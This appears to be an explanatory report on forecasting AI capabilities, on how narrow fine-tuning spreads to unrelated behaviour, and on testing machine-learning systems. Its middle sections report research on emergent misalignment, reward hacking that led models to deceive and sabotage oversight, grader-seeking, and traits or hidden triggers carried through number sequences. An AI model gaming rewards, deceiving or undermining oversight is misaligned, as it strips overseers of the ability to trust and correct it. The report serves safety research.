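### How often task scores follow a curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined experiments by Gadre and colleagues that covered 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its score, y, closely followed the curve y = a·e^(cx) + b, where x is the model's loss on a fixed validation text. Only 18 tasks (39%) qualified. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

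The choice of validation text also mattered. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader collection. They plotted the models' scores on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, against validation loss. RedPajama looked like the better training data when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. A developer choosing training data this way could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same models and scores.

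The 39% figure depends on the experiments behind it. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in a second set of experiments with a different setup. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second set, probably because the models were too similar in loss. Lourie and colleagues conclude that each developer has to check that a curve holds in their own setting before relying on it. This is easier for a company that trains many similar models than for an outsider with a few published ones.

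Developers get better forecasts when they replace the general loss with one specific to the task. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used models with 190 million to 1.3 billion weights to forecast individual task scores for models with 7 billion and 13 billion. The method predicts the loss on the task's correct answers from model size and data, then converts that loss into accuracy. The forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks. They were worse on other tasks, whose scores also fluctuated more during training. Some scores can therefore be predicted with modest compute, though a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards.

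The score also depends on how people use the finished model. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds prompt length to the formula, along with the limit on how much text the model can take in. The formula fitted the scores of versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, across prompt lengths spanning a factor of 10,000. A curve based only on training computation would predict the same score for every prompt length.

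### Forecasting from other scores

Outsiders usually can't train a series of small models of increasing size, and a company may release only a few sizes of each model. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a curve fitted to the three to five models in one family may be inaccurate. It instead pools results from many families and tasks and estimates a model's missing scores from known scores, much as a shop recommends a book based on other customers' purchases.

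Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) pooled public results differently. They treated scores on standard benchmarks as the result of a few underlying abilities, and assumed that each family of models converts computation into those abilities at its own rate. When they plotted performance against these abilities, several jumps that had looked emergent became S-shaped curves that they could predict from weaker models' results. However, the abilities are statistical summaries, and nobody has identified them with anything inside the models.

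Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead rate each question on 18 scales of demand, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it takes, and measure how often a model succeeds at each level. Developers can use the resulting profile to predict which new questions the model will get right, and to explain its failures in terms people can understand, by showing which abilities a question demanded more of than the model has. But the profile describes an existing model, so to forecast the next one, a developer would also have to predict that model's profile.

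The most accurate of these forecasts may be the hardest to explain. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of publicly available models. The network predicts a model's future accuracy from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. In this case forecasts improved without a better understanding of the models, and developers can't interpret how the forecasting network reaches its predictions either.

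### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss record

Most of this research uses small, public models. In November 2026, OpenAI released a rare record from large commercial ones. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most methods for building AI only make use of intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, a simpler and less interpretable process. It proposes that companies track that process by its loss, and use this measure to inform shared safety standards.

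The record gives log-perplexity, another name for the same loss. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. If the probability is 0.4, the result is about 0.92. Averaging this value over every token in the test text gives the log-perplexity.

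GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and OpenAI has since trained models that score below 0.8. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the model's typical probability for the correct token rises only from about 40% to 47%, yet OpenAI reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

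*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years, but at the new rate it takes less than one.

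The break does not prove that a scaling law failed, because the chart plots loss against date, whereas a scaling law relates loss to model size, data or computation. If OpenAI suddenly trained much larger models, the loss could fall quickly while every model stayed on the old curve. If the company found better methods, the curve moved. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help separate these explanations.

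A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that both happened. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up initial training for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity that had become available in the meantime. This is plausible and fits the flat stretch of nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 that Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But gw pieced the account together from public remarks and doesn't claim to know it is true.

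Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, after GPT-4, and that the published losses may not correct for this. That could distort the comparison with the oldest models, but it would not easily explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the concern that newer models train more heavily on code and so have an advantage on a test made of code. Vladimir Ivanov reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the losses of 19 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, correlated strongly across web text, code and miscellaneous data. This makes Ord's explanation less likely in general but does not rule it out for OpenAI's models.

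Even with a reliable loss curve, researchers still have to work out what a model can do at each level of loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could connect a loss of 0.76 with new mathematics only after it had built the model. overfeed.news reports that the company expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. Loss would fall from 0.76 to the middle of that range in about five months at the new rate, or just over three years at the old one. Since the forecast doesn't specify any particular ability, it will be hard to tell whether it came true.

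### What the loss leaves out

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI with Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after initial training. But loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses a reward signal.

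oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, which show how much the loss can miss.

| Model | Loss after initial training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3 on the index. Those two are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to that training. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

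The effect is visible across the industry. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. A forecast that assumed the slower rate would have been far too low, even if it had predicted every model's loss correctly. Epoch AI cautions that several things changed within a few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, and models spent more computation on each answer and wrote out their reasoning. One of its four measures, built from programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

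Ivanov tried to separate gains in initial training from everything else. He fitted the index scores of the 19 open-weight models to their loss and release date. For two models with the same loss, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average, while the best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress came from something other than lower loss, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that this figure applies directly to the leading closed models.

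The mismatch also runs in the other direction. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but the Epoch index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative hypothesis that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. The loss measures one prediction at a time, while a benchmark may let a model write thousands of tokens before it answers. METR proposed this explanation after both curves were known.

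A developer can also change the loss without changing what the model can do. Kaplan warns that training choices and the test format can affect the loss. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, but it could still be extremely capable.

### What forecasting adds to the diagnosis

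Developers can forecast the loss of a larger model well, and many individual scores fairly well, without knowing how the model works. But they have no way to tell in advance when the curves behind these forecasts will stop holding. The curves summarise models built with particular methods, and the largest forecasting errors described here came after developers changed those methods, first with reinforcement learning for reasoning and then, probably, with new approaches to initial training.

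Small experiments can lead developers to reject a better method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes techniques that help little, or do harm, in small models but become more useful as training computation grows. In one hypothetical example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but it makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A developer who tested it only at the small size might reasonably drop it. Testing at several sizes would reveal the trend, but the developer would still have to extrapolate without knowing why the benefit grows or where it stops growing.

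Lourie and colleagues think the unreliability may be temporary. They point out that neural networks used to be notoriously hard to train, and that training became routine as researchers learned how to design, initialise and optimise them. They want a theory that explains when scaling is predictable. Until there is one, a developer who plans to rely on a new ability, or guard against it, has to train the model and test for it.

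## How narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

The effects of small training runs can also be hard to predict. Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a few thousand examples of one task, hoping to change only its behaviour on that task. But the loss is computed only on those examples, so it doesn't penalise changes in the model's answers to other questions, and those answers depend on the same weights.

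A model with two weights can show how training on one input changes the output for another. Let f(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b, with both weights starting at 0, and let the only training example be the input (1, 1) with the answer 2. The loss has the same slope for both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally until each is 1. This changes the output for (1, 0) from 0 to 1, although that input was not in the training data. Weights of 2 and 0 would also fit the example but give 2 for (1, 0), and weights of 0 and 2 would give 0. The example doesn't determine which of these outputs is right. Gradient descent reaches 1 because it finds the fitting weights closest to their starting values.

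A small step of gradient descent on one input changes a neural network's output for another input in proportion to the inner product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the weights. This product is large when both outputs depend on the same weights in similar ways. Nobody can list in advance which of a language model's answers are linked like this, and experiments published in 2025 found links between behaviours that seem to have little in common.

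### Hostile answers after training on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an experiment they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out requests. In reply to harmless questions unrelated to code, it also told users that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful or illegal advice. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

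They also trained three control models. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, for purposes such as teaching. None of them became similarly hostile. The third control is the most informative because it changed only the apparent purpose of the code.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result.

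The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers chose their eight questions after seeing interesting answers, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. On the selected questions, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open-weight models they trained on insecure code, only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, showed it with both random seeds.

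Training on bad advice seems to cause more misalignment than training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of answers produced more misalignment than insecure code did. The study also cites experiments in which models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

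The result of the educational control did not replicate everywhere. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on Betley and colleagues' two data sets and found that the expected difference was absent or even reversed. Misaligned answers were rare in both cases, at 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose.

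Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early helps. In the runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. Betley and colleagues, who tracked a different model, concluded that early stopping would not be a simple fix. Even in Schreiber and Goldstein's more hopeful results, the last safe point ranged from step 8 to step 36 of a 40-step run, so a developer has to find it by testing each model for the unwanted behaviour.

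Some findings about reversing the effect may come from superficial features of the data. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misalignment in the OpenAI team's GPT-4o to 0.1%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similarly fast recovery after 40 examples of safe financial advice, and the recovered model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the recovered model again. Misalignment is also hard to measure with a single rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one behaviour.

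### Traits carried by number sequences

In emergent misalignment, a person can see that the training examples are bad. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible sign of it. They call this subliminal learning.

In the procedure that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in a small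 Qwen model.

Teacher and student usually have to start from the same weights for a trait to transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) passed number lists between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. Qwen students trained on an OLMo teacher's lists named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. OLMo students trained on a Qwen teacher's lists named cats 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a study that achieved transfer between different models with a broader range of prompts.

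Research summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) partly explains this transfer. It shows that instructing the teacher has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its internal activity, and that the student acquires a similar vector during fine-tuning. The vector makes the word "cat" more likely, but it also shifts the model's choice of digits at a few positions. A student trained to reproduce those digits can do so by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. Most of the transfer disappears when researchers leave those positions out of the training. The explanation also helps predict when transfer will fail. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that if adding the vector directly to a model doesn't induce a trait, students don't pick up that trait from the numbers either.

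Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. Without fine-tuning, their Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it named them 50.4% of the time when the test used the same system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) as the training, but only 12.9% of the time when the test had no system prompt. The effect weakened at very low and very high ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

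The effect is fragile in this set-up, but it is not trivial. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that number sequences and other unrelated data can transmit skills and hidden triggers as well as preferences. In one experiment, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, although students never matched their teachers.

### Reward hacking that spread

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to do this in its own coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. This experiment was closer to ordinary development than the earlier ones because the company actually used the training tasks.

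Earlier experiments had pointed in this direction, but no theory predicted how far the behaviour would spread. Betley and colleagues cite research from August 2025 in which reward hacking on harmless tasks led to emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study, a model trained to cheat on real coding problems also scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

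Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models have given mixed evidence. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, found low rates of misalignment, with error bars so wide that they could conclude little about the proposed remedy. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) averaged four or five training runs for each condition and found that reward hacking increased misalignment, while training environments that were harder to cheat reduced it.

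Training a model to reward-hack may make it more inclined to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, rather than make it malicious. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this inclination in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, wanted the opposite. In the other set, the preferences were swapped. The difference in how often the two copies used the style shows how far the model sides with the grader. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, training to reward-hack raised this difference from 33 to 86 percentage points. It rose far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to hack less thoroughly. A model that sides strongly with its grader could behave well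 under grading and badly elsewhere without any general wish to do harm.

### Changing the training prompt

Anthropic reduced the spread with inoculation prompting. During training, the prompt includes an instruction that openly requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, and developers remove it afterwards. The instruction makes bad answers more probable during training, which lowers their loss. If a model gives a bad answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.5 with it, the loss for that answer falls from about 4.6 to 0.7, leaving much less for training to change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument, in which the prompt "explains away" the bad examples.

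Experiments support the idea. Schreiber and Goldstein report that inoculation cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that prompts describing the behaviour worked, but an irrelevant prompt did not. Another 2025 paper with the same title found that instructions that elicited more of the behaviour before training generally protected better against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four tasks.

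But some prompts can still bring the behaviour back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a model that had learned to associate misconduct with a special marker in the prompt. Its misalignment score was 0.21 under the normal test prompt and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the internal state a prompt produces is a better predictor than the prompt's wording of whether the behaviour will return. A tester who compares only the wording of prompts could therefore miss some that bring the behaviour back.

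### Persona features and the easier lesson

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already imitate. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal features, which are patterns of activity that represent something recognisable, before and after training on bad answers. One feature that became more active, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed such answers. The change in the feature's activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

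The proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its initial training text. Strengthening a character that gives bad advice lowers the loss, because it makes all the bad training answers more likely at once, but it also brings out that character's opinions about dictators and crime. This fits the educational control, since a helpful teacher might also write insecure code when a student asks for it.

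In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models, all open-weight. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf ran a stricter test, using only the original model to locate the persona. Nadaf gave the model identical answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activity defined a small set of directions. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model made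 up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is strong evidence that the persona matters in that model. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could keep that behaviour while preventing the misalignment.

There may be more than one such persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the directions in which different bad data sets pushed OLMo models. Medical and financial advice pushed them in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04).

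The persona account does not yet explain why training a model to write insecure code also changes its other behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* shows that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Similarly, in the two-weight model, the solution that changed both weights required the smallest move. A persona could make the general solution efficient because one existing direction works for thousands of examples.

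If so, the cause lies partly in initial training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions form early in that stage and still work after post-training. But changing the training text may not be enough to prevent the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the amount of training text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI, and all four models still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

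*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead argues that narrow training wears away the model's safety training. This can't be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues produced misalignment in a model that had no post-training, and the OpenAI team did so in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

### Predicting the spread before training

An explanation is more useful to a developer if it can flag a bad data set before anyone trains on it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of prediction with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given data set would clearly increase one kind of misbehaviour. The questions cover 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. On a balanced set of questions, where guessing scores 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%.

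A more structured method reached 69.7%. An AI system rates how consistently the data encourages the misbehaviour in question and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the misbehaviour has appeared after other training runs and how often the target model already shows it. The broad rating was the most useful, which fits the persona account. Removing the examples this system flagged from a real training set reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions for most models. In longer simulated conversations, the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise.

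Other methods examine how the original model represents the data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a Qwen model's internal activity over a data set, added that average to the model's activity while it answered test questions, and took the answers as a forecast of how it would behave after training. They tried this on data sets that had been built to instil preferences, but in which keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found nothing wrong.

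| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. These results overstate how well the method predicts, because the researchers tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best one. A developer can't know which strength will work best before training the model.

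Developers can also screen training data by its projection on a trait direction. This direction is the difference between a model's average activity when it shows a trait and when it doesn't, scaled to length 1. Each training answer's score is the inner product of the direction and the activity that the answer produces. A high score suggests that the answer would push the model towards the trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight such directions to compare two ways of training a model on the same seven false facts. Only the sycophancy direction separated the two methods on all seven facts, and the paper warns that this difference is hard to interpret as a clear sign of misalignment.

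A short trial run can also give a warning. The OpenAI team found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment test still gave 0%. Nadaf found that the first training step predicted how far the model's answers to different questions would later shift, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But much of this correlation reflected how easily each answer shifts under any training, so it is weak evidence of whether a particular data set is dangerous.

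Most of these methods also need someone to choose in advance which trait to check for. *Knowingly Wrong* notes that its screen covers eight fixed traits and cannot flag a data set that causes some other problem. A developer using such a screen would have caught the original case only if they had thought to check a set of coding exercises for hostility towards humans.

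## Testing a system that has no written design

Testing software means looking for differences between what a system does and what it should do. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, uses roughly this definition for both ordinary programs and trained models. With an ordinary program, the tester has several things to rely on. Suppose an online shop charges £4 for delivery, but nothing on orders of £50 or more. That rule is the specification, and it also provides a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct output for a given input. Delivery should cost £4 on an order of £49.99 and nothing on an order of £50. The delivery function is separate from the functions for tax and payment, so the tester can check it alone. Its code has one path for orders under £50 and another for the rest, and the tester can make sure the tests run both.

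A trained model lacks some of these aids and offers only weak versions of the others. Its opacity is only part of the reason.

### Deciding what the correct output is

An image classifier has no written rule to test against, so its developers treat the labels people gave the photographs as the correct answers. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) describes the data itself as the oracle and gives examples of how it can fail. A model asked to name the most prominent object in a photograph of a bucket of oranges could reasonably answer "bucket" or "oranges", but the data set may accept only one. A developer who understood every computation inside the model would still have to decide which answer to count as correct.

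Labels can also mislead because of how the data was split. In a project that used photographs to measure food waste, 75% of the labels in the test set did not appear in the training data, so the test score was a poor measure of what the model had learned. *DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, 2026) reports that its tool found this mistake. The tool runs standard checks on the data and the model, then has language-model agents interpret the results. It has had little validation so far, but anyone could have confirmed this finding by comparing the training and test labels.

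For some tasks there are no labels to collect. The oil company in the Peltarion study, for example, wanted to know how much a well would yield before paying to drill it. Computer scientists noticed this problem long before neural networks became common. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker used the term "non-testable" for programs without a usable oracle, meaning a practical way to check whether their output is correct.

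Language models do have written specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. But a prose rule, such as one against flattery, is much less exact than the shop's delivery rule. The tester has to decide which replies count as flattery, and can't inspect the rule in code because no line of code carries it out.

One substitute for an oracle is a second system that does the same job. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gave the same inputs to several models and looked for disagreements. If one self-driving model turns left where the others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) points out that separately built systems can make the same error. For example, models trained on the same mislabelled photographs may give the same wrong answer.

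### Parts that have no job description

Programmers test a large program piece by piece because each piece has its own requirements. A tester can isolate a neuron in a trained network, feed it numbers and record what it returns, but nobody has stated what it should return. Zhang and colleagues note that a model's low accuracy usually comes from a combination of causes, including the training data, the training program and the framework (the software library that supplies standard operations). One component can amplify or hide another's errors, so a wrong output does not show where the fault lies.

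The software around a model is easier to test. Frameworks are ordinary software whose operations have definitions, so the same model should give the same outputs on two frameworks, apart from rounding. A tester can run the model on both and compare. Seca reports that Audee, a tool based on this kind of comparison, found 26 previously unknown bugs in deep-learning frameworks.

Better understanding of a trained model could make it easier to test. If researchers could establish what a group of neurons is for, a tester could check whether the group does that job.

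### Checking one output against another

Metamorphic testing can find faults without an oracle by checking how two outputs relate to each other. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a program that gives clearly different values for 1.3 and π − 1.3 has a fault.

A tester can do the same with a model that steers a car. The tester first chooses a relation, for example that slightly darkening a photograph of the road should leave the steering angle almost unchanged. The tester then gives the model a photograph, which needs no label, and a darker copy, and compares the two angles, allowing a difference of perhaps two degrees. If the model steers 12° left for the original and 11° left for the copy, it passes. If it steers 12° left and then 8° right, it fails, because the two angles cannot both be correct for the same road. Pei and colleagues found a failure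 of this kind in DAVE-2, a self-driving model from Nvidia, which correctly turned left in one image but turned right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker version.

The test misses any fault that affects both outputs in the same way, so a model that steers into the guardrail in both images passes. The tester can add more relations, such as requiring that mirroring the photograph reverse the steering direction. This would catch a model that always steers 8° right, which the darkening test would miss. A model that always drives straight ahead would still pass both tests, even on a sharp bend.

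The mirror relation is also not strictly true, since traffic keeps to one side of the road. Seca, who lists 21 relations from earlier research, distinguishes properties that a correct program must have from properties that users merely expect. A program that breaks a necessary property has a fault, but when it breaks an expected one, someone has to decide whether the program or the user is right.

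A correct implementation of a neural network has fewer properties that must strictly hold than a correct implementation of a simpler method. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new item by finding the most similar stored examples. Shuffling the stored examples should not change its answers, except where there are ties, so any other change reveals a bug. A neural network's results depend on the order of its training examples, so if accuracy drops by half a point after a shuffle, the tester cannot tell whether the training code has a bug. A theory that predicted how much the order should matter would make shuffling a useful test for neural networks.

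Writing good relations also takes a lot of work when a system accepts a wide range of inputs, according to Marijan and Gotlieb, who see potential in having machine learning generate the relations.

### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary programs often measure code coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. A £60 order runs one of the two paths in the shop's delivery function, and adding a £10 order runs the other, so the two tests together cover 100% of the paths. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because the same short program of multiplications and additions runs for every input. One randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage in most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested.

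They proposed neuron coverage as a replacement:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) / (total number of neurons)

The tester chooses the threshold t. Nothing in the network determines which value is right, yet the choice can change the coverage score greatly. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the formula with a network of six neurons, with outputs scaled to between 0 and 1. For one input, four neurons have outputs above 0, so coverage is 67% at t = 0. Only one has an output above 0.75, so coverage is 17% at t = 0.75.

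The single random input that ran all the code covered less than 10% of the neurons. To cover more, Pei and colleagues used a procedure much like gradient descent, but changed the input instead of the weights. At each step, they altered an image or other input so that similar models would give different outputs for it and more neurons would become active. The procedure found thousands of errors in 15 models. The inputs it generated covered 34.4% more neurons, on average, than the same number of randomly picked inputs.

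The procedure pursued disagreement and coverage at the same time, so its success does not show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults found in such studies probably came from the deliberate search for errors. The researchers divided a network's possible activity into small regions, as several coverage measures do, and found that inputs that fool the network were spread throughout these regions, while natural inputs were very sparse. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached a similarly sceptical conclusion.

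Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link more directly. They started with two standard algorithms that alter an image slightly until a model gives a wrong output, and added a second goal of spreading activity over more neurons. By varying the weight given to this goal, among other settings, they generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight models. They checked whether the sets with higher coverage exposed more errors. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. The researchers conclude that testers should not generate tests by trying to maximise neuron coverage, though they do not conclude that it is useless. The study looked only at errors caused by small deliberate changes to an input, so coverage could in principle be better at finding other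 faults.

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) studied whether coverage is related to a model's quality and whether tests chosen for coverage are useful for retraining it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the work with nine models and four data sets. Model quality did not rise with coverage, and tests that raised coverage were no better for retraining than other tests. A gradient search for errors, with no coverage goal, found more failures.

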